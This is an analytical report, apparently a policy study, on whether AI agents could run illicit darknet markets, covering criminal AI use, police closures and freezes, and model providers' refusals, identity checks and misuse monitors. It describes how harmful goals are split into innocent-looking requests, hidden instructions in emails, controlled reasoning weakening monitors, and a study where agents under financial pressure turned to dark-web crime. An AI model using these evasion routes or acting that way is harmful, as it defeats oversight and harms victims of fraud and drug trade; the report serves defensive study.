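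Scam groups use AI to converse with victims, which is similar to the work of a market's support staff. The romance-scam chatbot had more than 10,000 users a month and worked in several languages. Sophia (2026) reports that a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men used ChatGPT for advertisements and promotional text, and that OpenAI thought the service probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. An agent that can keep a victim engaged in Japanese or Korean could presumably also handle vendors' complaints about late withdrawals.

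Even so, AI does not seem to have replaced the workers in scam compounds. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian group found signs of human trafficking and forced labour. The group used ChatGPT for much the same tasks that OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) listed: scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. One explanation is that AI still can't run a long scam reliably. Another is that forced labour costs so little that replacing it would save little money. A drug market that pays its moderators $50,000 a year has a stronger reason to automate.

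### How widely criminals use AI

Most criminals seem to use AI for more ordinary things than the published cases suggest. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found in June that they mainly used it to speed up routine tasks such as writing scam messages, translating, forging documents and sorting stolen data. Rapid7, a security company, had expected more interest in fully autonomous hacking. Security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate new threats, so this finding deserves a little more weight than an alarming one would.

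Anthropic's September report seems to suggest otherwise, since AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. But Anthropic picked the most notable cases and warned that they weren't typical. Rapid7 published before the latest models came out, and criminals' interest in agents may have grown since. In October, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool on forums and that talk about AI agents there had risen by 67%, although talk is a poor measure of use.

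Many of the AI tools sold to criminals are not what their sellers claim. The original WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, closed in August 2023, but sellers still use the name for products that share none of its code. Rapid7 found that these are often commercial models with special instructions added. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details. Someone who bought a ready-made agent to run a market could be cheated in the same way.

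Criminals who want a good model often steal access to one. A stolen API key, the code that gives software access to a paid AI service, lets a criminal use the model at the victim's expense and makes the activity look like the victim's. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. An agent operator could do the same, but each key works only until its rightful owner or the model provider notices. Losing a key would disrupt a market more than a hacker who can wait for the next one, because a market has orders and disputes to handle every day.

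### Does AI make scams more profitable?

Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency tracing company, found that scam operations with payment links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The company interprets this roughly 4.5-fold gap as a sign that AI makes scams more efficient and persuasive.

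Large operations may simply buy more tools. Suppose that large operations earn $5 million and small ones $0.5 million, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the operations that buy from AI vendors are large, but only 5% of the others are, the averages are

0.60 × $5m + 0.40 × $0.5m = $3.2m

0.05 × $5m + 0.95 × $0.5m = $0.725m

These are almost exactly the reported figures, in a world where AI has no effect at all.

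The two groups are also hard to separate. A scammer who pays for ChatGPT with a bank card, or uses a stolen key, would count as having no link to an AI vendor because there is no cryptocurrency payment to trace. Chainalysis is also more likely to find a link for an operation that makes thousands of payments than for one that makes ten. AI probably helps scammers, since they keep paying for it, but the comparison can't show how much. A better test would follow the same operations before and after they began to use AI, alongside similar ones that did not.

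Visible use of AI might lose sellers some business on darknet markets. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets*, published on 4 December 2026, examined a year of posts on Dread, a forum for darknet market discussion and advertising. It found that sellers were using AI to automate their work and that this gave some potential buyers second thoughts. Sales take place elsewhere, so the posts can't show whether those buyers bought less. Their doubts were about vendors rather than market operators, but a buyer who distrusts an AI-written listing may well distrust an AI that holds the payment.

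### Has an agent run a market yet?

There is no confirmed case of an agent running an illicit marketplace, either for an owner or without one.

A few reports might look like exceptions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, described a malicious agent that was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Although the title calls the agent rogue, somebody presumably started it and may be collecting the coins. Mining is also much simpler than running a market, since it involves no customers to win over or disputes to settle.

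*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examined how an agent might turn to crime without its owner wanting it to. The researchers had agents run simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Agents under financial pressure often chose harmful ways to recover their losses, including activity on the dark web. The researchers had made those options available, so the experiment is better evidence of what agents are willing to do than of what they could manage in a real market.

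The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. A model provider sees only what happens on its own models, and criminals may use several at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. If a marketplace's owner runs an open-weight model, no provider sees how it is used. A scrape of the site can show that a dispute was settled, but not whether a person or an AI settled it. Court records can arrive years late, as they did for Empire and Dream Market.

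The more likely an agent-run market would be to come to light, the more strongly the lack of reports suggests that none exists. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that one exists. If such a market had a 90% chance of being exposed by now, the lack of reports should cut that belief to about 1% (0.01 / 0.91). If the chance of exposure was 20%, the belief should fall only to about 8% (0.08 / 0.98).

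An agent running a market of Empire's size would have a fairly high chance of being exposed, because thousands of vendors would argue with it and compare its answers on Dread, and tracing companies would follow the money. In trials in which AI ran lawful businesses, the best public models were still losing money and struggling to find customers in December 2026, which is another reason to doubt that a large agent-run market exists. A small market that an agent runs for its owner would be much easier to miss, as would an agent that has quietly taken over the moderators' work on an established market, since the owner would have good reason not to tell customers.

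## What have arrests, seizures and freezes achieved, and which would work against an agent?

As far as anyone knows, police have never acted against a market run by an AI agent, so the evidence about what would work comes from markets run by people. Studies of many closures found that trade usually recovered within days or weeks, even when the operator went to prison. If an agent had no owner, police would have no operator to arrest, but arresting operators has rarely reduced the drug trade for long.

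### How quickly trade recovers

ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, used bitcoin's public ledger to follow 31 darknet markets from June 2011 to July 2019. In that time 24 of them closed: 12 in exit scams, nine in police raids and three by their operators' choice. Chainalysis grouped the addresses that seemed to belong to the same user or market, which gave about 133 million transactions among 38 million users. Such grouping can be wrong, but its estimate that Hansa received about $61 million is fairly close to the $50 million of sales in the database that the Dutch police copied.

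After each closure, total trade across the markets fell, then recovered in an average of nine days (the median was three). These recovery times are imprecise because the researchers worked from weekly totals that they had smoothed over months. They also tracked users and found that, five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85% of what they would have expected without the closure.

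The users who moved were also the bigger traders, with a median trade of $3,883, against $387 for those who didn't move. About two thirds of the users who moved went to the same market in the first week, usually one of the largest. This makes sense, because buyers and vendors want to be where they can find each other.

The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to policing. It combines raids with exit scams when it measures recovery, and it covers only bitcoin, so it can't show how Monero users behave.

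*Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examined a single police action, Operation Onymous, and found a slower recovery. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States arrested 17 people and closed Silk Road 2.0, Cloud Nine and Hydra (not the later Russian market of that name). The study used Branwen's scrapes of these three markets and two that survived, Agora and Evolution. The data covered 41 weeks up to and including the operation and 21 weeks after it.

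Weekly sales, estimated from reviews, stayed below their old level for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't touched. They then rose above it, and seemed to be about twice as high two months after the operation as before it. The number of active vendors had nearly recovered within a month. Drug prices didn't rise, although economists often expect enforcement to work like a tax that dealers pass on to customers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni point out that dealers may have kept their prices the same and sent weaker drugs or smaller amounts.

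Many vendors seemed to quit. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. Among vendors who also had a shop on a surviving market before the closures, 86% were still selling after four weeks.

The 6% may be consistent with the finding that most regular users move within days, because the two studies measured different things. ElBahrawy and colleagues followed payments, mostly by buyers, while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched vendors' usernames. A vendor who took a new name but kept the same bitcoin wallet would count as having moved in the first study and as having quit in the second. The scrapes were also irregular and incomplete, so they could easily have missed small vendors.

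Exit scams can drive away vendors too. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets from 2013 to 2015. It found that the number of vendor names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution's exit scam. Evolution was the largest market at the time, so the comparison doesn't prove that theft frightens vendors more than arrests do.

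### Why a takeover may do more damage than a closure

When police close a market, its vendors can usually take their reputations to another. Many sign messages with a private encryption key, and a vendor who uses the same key on a new market can prove to old customers who they are. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* reports that within hours of the drug market Archetyp closing in June 2025, vendors were on forums proving their identities and reassuring buyers.

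When police secretly take over a marketplace, its vendors risk being identified if they keep using their old names. After the Dutch police revealed in July 2017 that they had been running Hansa, its vendors had to assume that police might have linked their usernames and keys to their real identities. A vendor who changed names to avoid that risk lost the reputation attached to the old one.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for signs of this on Dream Market, which became the largest market after AlphaBay and Hansa closed. They scraped its forum daily and identified 220 vendors who registered in July and August 2017. They then looked up each vendor in a search engine that connected accounts on different markets by username and key.

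About 50% of the vendors had come from AlphaBay, 8% had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history. Arrivals from Hansa stopped growing just after the police announcement, while the number of vendors with no traceable history kept rising. Of the 131 vendors with a traceable history, about a third had changed their username, their key or both.

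The researchers conclude that many vendors threw away their reputations and started again. This is plausible, but the low number from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks because Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, receiving about 12% as much money in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data. If Hansa's vendors had moved at the same rate as AlphaBay's 110, one would expect about 13 of them, but the study found about four. Some of the vendors without a history must have been real beginners, and the researchers don't report how many beginners joined in a normal month. The study also covers only about six weeks after the announcement.

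Starting over under a new name costs a vendor about $10,700 (half of 13 × $1,650) if a good reputation is worth about $1,650 a week, as *Dealing with Uncertainty* estimated, and takes 13 weeks to rebuild at a steady rate. A vendor who would pay $500,000 to stay out of prison should switch if doing so cuts the chance of arrest by more than about two percentage points. Police don't need to identify many vendors to make the others believe a new name would reduce their risk that much.

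### Operation TorNado

Police can also use a closed market's records to find its customers. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, targeted people who had traded on five markets already offline (Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door), and also covered forums, single-vendor shops and encrypted messaging services. Police in 14 countries arrested 354 vendors and buyers, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). The United States made 132 of the arrests, the UK 59, Hungary 45 and Germany 41. Finland made only one arrest but carried out 159 interrogations.

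*Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026) explains how the investigations followed from the earlier closures. Archetyp's servers were in the Netherlands, and Dutch police had identified Bohemia's administrators in 2024. Europol's analysts traced payments on the blockchain and compared information from different countries to pick out the main targets. Two brothers in Florida were among those arrested. Prosecutors say they sold fake oxycodone pills containing nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids, under the name "BarbaraWhite". No court has yet ruled on the charges.

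*Darknet-Razzia* (Frank, 2026) reports that police seized about 5.75 tonnes of drugs, 209 firearms, more than a million prescription tablets, and over $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency. The money comes to about $660,000 for each person arrested, so some of them were probably large dealers.

Similar operations have taken place every year or two. In 2021, Dark HunTOR used what Eurojust called a "trove of evidence" from the servers of one seized market, DarkMarket, and led to 150 arrests. SpecTor led to 288, according to the IRS's *Largest international operation against darknet trafficking of fentanyl and opioids* (2023). RapTor led to 270 in 2025, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency.

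An ordinary user's risk of arrest is still small. Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, so even if everyone arrested in TorNado had used it, that would be about one arrest for every 1,700 users. Vendors presumably face a much higher risk, since police have more reason to pursue them. Arrest totals don't show whether people bought or sold fewer drugs afterwards, and Europol warns that criminals move quickly to new platforms when a market closes.

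### The action against Xinbi

The action against Xinbi Guarantee in September 2026 targeted its channels, money and suppliers in the same week. On Monday 7 September, a US court authorised the seizure of the Telegram channels where Xinbi's vendors advertised. On Wednesday, the Treasury sanctioned Xinbi and two companies it accused of supporting the marketplace. One was Anwen Technology, a Cambodian developer that made the XinbiPay payment app. The other was SafeW Technology, a Singapore company whose encrypted messaging app Xinbi's merchants and money launderers allegedly used.

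The government also seized $52.8 million in 52 wallets, with help from the stablecoin issuer Tether. Two of the wallets held $12 million and had collected payments from vendors, according to Reddick. Most of the others allegedly belonged to money launderers and scammers.

Xinbi told its users that it "strongly condemns Tether's arbitrary freezing of addresses" and that it would move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. But by 10 September the marketplace seemed to be offline, and Telegram had deleted Xinbi's main channels and banned linked usernames (Muncaster, 2026, *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*). Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch, but that the sanctions would make this very hard.

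The $52.8 million frozen was only about three or four days of Xinbi's turnover. The freeze may matter more as a warning to everyone else that a guarantee marketplace can't promise payments are safe if a third party might freeze them at any moment.

Moving to USDD would reduce this risk, but vendors used to being paid in Tether's currency would have to accept a less familiar one. Many would presumably swap it for Tether's to pay their own suppliers, and Tether could then freeze the money.

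Earlier actions against guarantee marketplaces used fewer tools at once and achieved less. After Telegram removed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled by December, according to TRM Labs. The UK sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, but it still had thousands of vendors in early September. This suggests that removing channels or imposing sanctions works better alongside freezing money, though a single case can't show which measure had the most effect. Xinbi's vendors may also regroup on another marketplace, as Huione's did.

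### Which tools depend on who runs the market

If an agent ran a market, police could still use most of these tools.

| Tool | What it depends on | What changes if an agent runs the market |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting the operator | A person at the top whom police can find | An owner's arrest may not stop the agent; with no owner, there is nobody to arrest |
| Arresting vendors and buyers | Records, traced payments and undercover work | Little, unless the agent keeps fewer records |
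| Seizing servers | Finding every working copy | The agent may restart from a copy elsewhere |
| Removing channels | The messaging company's cooperation | The agent could open new channels faster, but users would still have to find them |
| Freezing money | A currency whose issuer can freeze it | An agent with no other money may be unable to pay its bills |
| Sanctioning suppliers | Companies that want to keep doing lawful business | An agent with no owner would have nobody to find replacements for it |
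| Intercepting parcels | Goods that travel by post | The agent would have more disputes that it can't judge |

Arrests would lose more of their effect against an agent than seizures or freezes would, because the agent can keep running after its owner is arrested. Police who arrest the owner may get the passwords and can stop the profits from reaching the owner, but they also have to seize the servers or get someone to turn the agent off.

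That loss may be larger than the studies suggest. They measure how trade recovers after one market closes, not how many more people would open markets if no operator ever went to prison. A 30- or 40-year sentence might deter hundreds of potential operators, and the data would not show it. Owners who believed an agent would protect them from prison might start more markets, even if they were wrong.

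Arresting vendors and buyers should work about as well against a market run by an agent as against one run by people, since people would still have to mail the drugs and collect the money. ICE agents in New York once posed as a money launderer on darknet markets, exchanging vendors' cryptocurrency for dollars. They identified enough vendors to open more than 90 cases, and the operation led to about three dozen arrests. This method works no matter who runs the market, because vendors want cash. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also recommend concentrating on the biggest vendors, since a small fraction of vendors make a large share of the sales.

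An agent could make these cases harder by deleting each buyer's address as soon as the vendor had posted the order. But buyers would have to trust that it had done so, as Incognito's users did. Deleting records would also make the agent worse at judging disputes, because it needs a history of a buyer's orders and complaints to recognise one who keeps claiming that parcels never arrived.

Intercepting parcels would make those claims even harder to judge. Suppose a market the size of Empire has 43 disputes a day and all of its 4,300 daily orders go by post. If customs officers seized 2% of the parcels, 86 more buyers a day would truthfully report that nothing had come, and the vendors would reply, also truthfully, that they had posted the orders. Disputes would triple, and dishonest buyers could more easily pass as honest ones. Interception can't stop stolen data or other digital goods, so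 it would have little effect on a guarantee marketplace like Xinbi.

A freeze could do more harm to an agent with no owner than to a human operator. A person whose marketplace accounts are frozen can pay for a new server with savings or money borrowed from a friend. The agent may have nothing except its wallets, and if it can't pay its next bill, it stops running. A freeze works only on a currency whose issuer can freeze balances. Bitcoin and Monero have no issuer, so an agent running an ordinary darknet market could avoid freezes by using them. An agent running a guarantee marketplace would find that harder, because its customers want digital dollars.

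Sanctions can work without deterring the agent itself if they deter the companies that supply it. In Xinbi's case, too, they targeted suppliers by naming the developers of its payment and messaging apps. Companies that rent out servers or sell access to AI models are other suppliers that might cut an agent off.

### Could an agent reopen faster than its users return?

An agent that kept copies of its software and data elsewhere might reopen within hours of losing a server. A human team usually takes longer. Silk Road closed on 2 October 2013, and Silk Road 2.0, which some of its former moderators helped to run, opened 35 days later. Seizing servers might achieve little if each closure takes police years of work and the agent undoes it overnight.

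But time offline is only a small part of the damage to a market. Suppose police need two years to find a market each time. A team that takes 35 days to reopen would be offline about 4.6% of the time, and an agent that takes one day about 0.1%. Neither would lose much business if its users waited.

Users move soon after a market closes, which gives an agent that can reopen quickly an advantage. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, the market that gained most from a closure began gaining trade after about two days and stopped after about six. A team that takes a month to reopen returns after most users have settled elsewhere. An agent that reopened the next day could reach them while they were still choosing. It would try to recruit the most popular vendors first, and they would probably be in a hurry to move. Waldner and Moeller, in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*,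 point out that popular vendors lose more sales by waiting, while less popular ones do better to see where others go.

Those users might not come back to the same market. A site using the name Silk Road 3.0 appeared within hours of the seizure of Silk Road 2.0 in 2014, but Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that sales on Evolution, a large rival, grew rapidly in the following months. Buyers were evidently willing to use an open rival instead of a site with the old name.

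Police may also have seized the money in escrow. In the earlier example of a market with $3 million in escrow and $0.4 million in monthly fees, repaying everyone would take seven and a half months of fees, before running costs. If the market didn't repay its users, they would have to trust it again just after losing money there.

After Hansa, users might also suspect a police trap if a market reopened very quickly, and the agent's familiar style and signing key wouldn't rule that out. Vendors can rebuild trust more easily than the operator because customers can judge them by whether the next parcel arrives.

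An agent would recover best if it had never held its users' money. With shared-key escrow, buyers and vendors could complete most orders without the market. The agent could then reopen with little to repay, and seizing its servers would do much less damage. Police would have to rely more on the vendors they could identify, the parcels they could intercept and the companies that kept the agent running.

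## What can model providers and other AI suppliers do?

An agent that runs on a commercial model sends the model provider almost everything it reads and writes, including complaints, rulings and messages to vendors. Police have rarely been able to see this much of a market while it was open. But the provider has to find the market among a huge number of lawful customers.

### Identity checks

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for government identification and biometric data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The policy doesn't specify when Anthropic will ask. A personal blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (ypyl, 2026), says the company asks for a photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or an underage user.

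Business subscriptions are exempt from these checks. Customers who use the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, are also exempt, according to ypyl. An agent running a market would normally use the API, so the checks would not cover it.

Providers vet some customers more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model, but says Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to approved people and organisations. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work on its Astra model to a group of testers at first. An agent running a marketplace wouldn't need either kind of access for routine tasks such as settling disputes about late parcels.

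No published evidence seems to show how many criminals identity checks keep out. Criminals already steal API keys and pay people to open accounts, so a determined owner could probably use someone else's name. The checks would still make each new account slower and more expensive to get. They also require lawful users to hand over a passport and a picture of their face, and some have good reason to keep their name separate from questions about an illness or a legal problem.

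### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test whether they do by giving agents harmful tasks that take several steps. One test, AgentHarm, has 44 public tasks in eight categories, including fraud. Each task comes in four versions with different amounts of guidance, for a total of 176. The agent works with simulated tools, such as an imitation search engine, so it can't do real damage. As *When Refusals Fail* (2025) explains, the test measures both how often the agent refuses and how much of the harmful task it completes. The second measure is needed because an agent can agree to a harmful task and then fail to complete it.

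A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful tasks, so researchers now often pair each harmful task with a similar harmless one. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) used 101 such pairs from AgentHarm and 65 from LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks that include web browsing and social media.

Anthropic runs its own tests before releasing a model. In one, it gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and repeats each request ten times. In another, it gives a computer-using agent 112 malicious tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse.

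| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

These results are for the models alone, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious coding requests than the other models but more malicious computer tasks, so a good score on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The figures are only a rough guide because none of the test's three risk areas is specifically about running a marketplace.

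Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run a deceptive political campaign for several weeks on simulated social media, where it had to cope with account bans. At the highest difficulty, it scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. The fully trained model refused to take part, though it evidently had the skill to run a long operation against a platform's rules. The campaign's targets were also simulated, so the scores don't show that it would have persuaded real people.

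Training models to refuse more harmful requests can also make them refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more acceptable ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar pattern for biology. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when it has flagged a user as high-risk, so most other users don't face the stricter refusals.

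People sometimes get past all of these safeguards. But a market needs its agent to work continuously, so even occasional refusals can be a nuisance. If a dispute takes 20 messages and the model has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each one, only about 36% of disputes finish without a refusal (0.95²⁰). In practice, refusals are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has accepted a case as lawful will probably finish it. The owner could also send refused cases to a different model or a person.

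### Steps that look lawful

A model can refuse illicit work only if it recognises the work as illicit. Suppose it is given a dispute in which a buyer paid $108 for a package that never came and the seller has a tracking number. Without the listing, it cannot determine whether the package contained shoes or cocaine. Requests to repair a website, translate a complaint or write a polite reply about a delayed withdrawal look equally innocent. Even the rare decisions that the owners of past markets kept for themselves, such as setting a commission, are ordinary business questions.

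*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions as part of a fraudulent scheme. Honest job applicants make the same requests, and the paper concludes that the provider could have detected the misuse only by looking at many prompts together.

A model that refused every request of this kind would be useless to lawful shops. So the remaining controls have to rely on context, which requires the provider to monitor more of its customers' activity.

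### Automated screening

A monitor is a second program, often another language model, that reads an agent's work and raises an alarm or stops the agent. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some transcripts, a user had divided a harmful goal into three to 13 harmless-looking requests. In others, a third party had hidden an instruction in an email or other document that the agent read.

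The most effective monitors judged the agent's actions. They gave a harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a harmless one about 95% of the time for divided tasks and 99% of the time for hidden instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time for hidden instructions, where random guessing would score 50%.

The monitors were much worse at noticing when the harm began. In one transcript, the agent agreed to send a fraudulent email at message 25 and passed on the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm was useful only between those two messages. On divided tasks, all the monitors often raised their first alarm too early or too late. This matters less for a market than for a single theft, because a market keeps operating, and an alarm in the second week can still prevent sales in the third.

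The transcripts are easier to assess than a real market's conversations in one way, because each contains a complete crime. A real market's agent might judge each dispute in a separate conversation that mentions only a buyer, a vendor and a missing parcel.

OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's use of tools outside the company. The monitor can pause or end an agent's work, and OpenAI admits that it may sometimes interrupt legitimate activity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it mainly checks for agents that exceed their user's instructions, so it might not stop an agent whose owner told it to run a drug market. It would be more useful against an agent that started committing crimes while its owner thought it was running a lawful business.

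Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied 61% of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning could leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI found that monitors did much better when they also read the agent's actions. This should help detect illicit markets, because an agent that settles a dispute has to produce a ruling, which a monitor can read.

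How much monitoring disrupts lawful users depends on how cautiously the provider sets its monitors. Anthropic's monitors for biology and cybersecurity switch risky requests to an older model instead of refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's monitors will also block some harmless uses. A monitor for illicit markets would presumably flag some lawful users too, mostly small shops that sell unusual goods or take cryptocurrency.

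### Reviewing everything an account does

A single message about a missing parcel reveals almost nothing, but a thousand of them can reveal a lot. Suppose that one API account in 100,000 belongs to an illicit market. Suppose also that a certain kind of message, such as a dispute between two people who use no real names and pay in cryptocurrency, is three times as likely to come from such a market as from a lawful business. One such message raises the odds that the account belongs to a market from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If the messages are independent, each further one triples the odds, and after 12 they are

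3¹² / 100,000 ≈ 5.3 to 1,

a probability of about 84%. A market with 43 disputes a day would produce 12 in about seven hours.

Real messages are not independent. A lawful business that trades video game items for cryptocurrency would repeatedly produce the same kind of dispute and look as guilty as an illicit marketplace. A good review would therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as what the vendors sell, how they get paid and which goods the rules ban.

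*Magnet* (2026) argues that detection fails mainly because monitors keep no record of a session after it ends. It recommends tracking what a user has got the model to produce over time, instead of guessing the user's intentions from one conversation. In 2025, Anthropic used evidence from separate sessions to uncover hackers who had split their work into innocent-looking tasks. OpenAI already combines warning signs from several conversations to identify users who may be planning violence or self-harm.

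The best published test of such a system is by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They studied cyberattacks divided among several accounts. Ordinary monitors caught only about a fifth of these attacks at a modest rate of false alarms. The new system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

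| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | System | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary monitor | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouping across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary monitor | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The grouping system was better in both settings, and it caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Six people who knew fully how it worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. Their attempts exposed flaws that the researchers fixed, and showed that the system also caught other kinds of misuse, because people who found a promising trick tended to reuse it from new accounts.

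However, a large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the system's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly stop about 15,000 of them. So an alarm can be a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to justify a ban.

A market may be easier to find this way than a hacking campaign, because its agent applies the same rules to the same vendors thousands of times, while the hackers in the study had only a few dozen steps to hide. The disputes would still look alike if they were spread over many accounts. But lawful marketplaces are just as repetitive, so the system would also have to distinguish illicit markets from lawful ones.

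### The privacy objection

To find one illicit market, a provider has to keep and compare records of its other users' activity too. People tell AI models about their health, marriages and business plans, often believing that nobody will read what they write. A year of combined conversations reveals more than any single one, whether about a market or a person.

The people most likely to be flagged by mistake also have the most to lose. Someone who uses drugs and wants to know whether a pill is dangerous may write much like a darknet buyer. A researcher studying copies of Hansa's database would upload thousands of drug listings and disputes. If either expected to be reported to the police, they might stop asking for help, and the drug user might take the pill.

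Providers can limit the intrusion by having software review records first, deleting those that raise no suspicion, and letting staff read only the rest. But each limit also makes an illicit market harder to detect. If a provider deletes all records after a week, it can still recognise a market that handles 43 disputes a day, but it could miss one that handles two. The objection is therefore strongest against permanent records, because a provider would need them mainly to find small markets.

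### Bans and shared intelligence

A provider can close an account when it is confident that the account is being used to run a market. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly announce that they have banned accounts used for fraud, but the announcements rarely show whether the customers stopped or came back under another name.

How much a ban disrupts the marketplace depends on how quickly the owner can replace the account. Suppose the provider takes two days to detect each new account. If the owner needs an hour to get another, the agent works about 98% of the time (48 of every 49 hours). If the owner needs a week, the agent works only about 22% of the time (two of every nine days), and buyers will probably go elsewhere. So even if identity checks can't keep criminals out, they could make bans much more effective by slowing down replacement. This assumes that the owner has no spare accounts and can't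 switch to another company's model.

A mistaken ban could seriously harm a lawful customer whose business depends on its agent. Providers can reduce this harm by warning the customer first and having a person hear appeals, although a warning gives a criminal time to move the marketplace elsewhere.

If model providers shared information, an agent would find it harder to switch between them. Suppose an agent uses models from three companies, each of which independently has a 30% chance of detecting it in a given month. If they don't share their findings, the chance that all three cut it off that month is 2.7% (0.3³). If the first to notice tells the others and they act on it, the chance is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Sharing would also spread mistakes, since a customer wrongly accused by one company could lose access to all three. The companies could reduce that risk by sharing evidence, such as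 the market's web address, and leaving each recipient to check it.

Police can sometimes do more with the information than a provider can. An account's payment records might identify the owner, and its conversations might show where the market's servers are. Police might even prefer that the provider leave the account open for a while, much as Dutch police kept Hansa running. According to ypyl, Anthropic's revised policy lets it share conversations when it has a "good faith belief" that it should, without waiting for a subpoena. If that is accurate, the company can act faster, but its customers have to trust its judgment instead of a court's.

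### Models that no provider can switch off

An owner who runs an open-weight model privately avoids all of these controls and can remove the model's refusals. So it matters how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which are available only through the companies that run them.

Estimates of the gap vary with the test. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for narrower skills. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a larger gap on those with private questions. One likely reason is that public questions end up in models' training data, which inflates scores on public tests.

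| Test | Groups compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Chinese and Western models | About 111 days | Andon Labs |
| Index of general ability | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
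| Private tests | Open-weight and closed models | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

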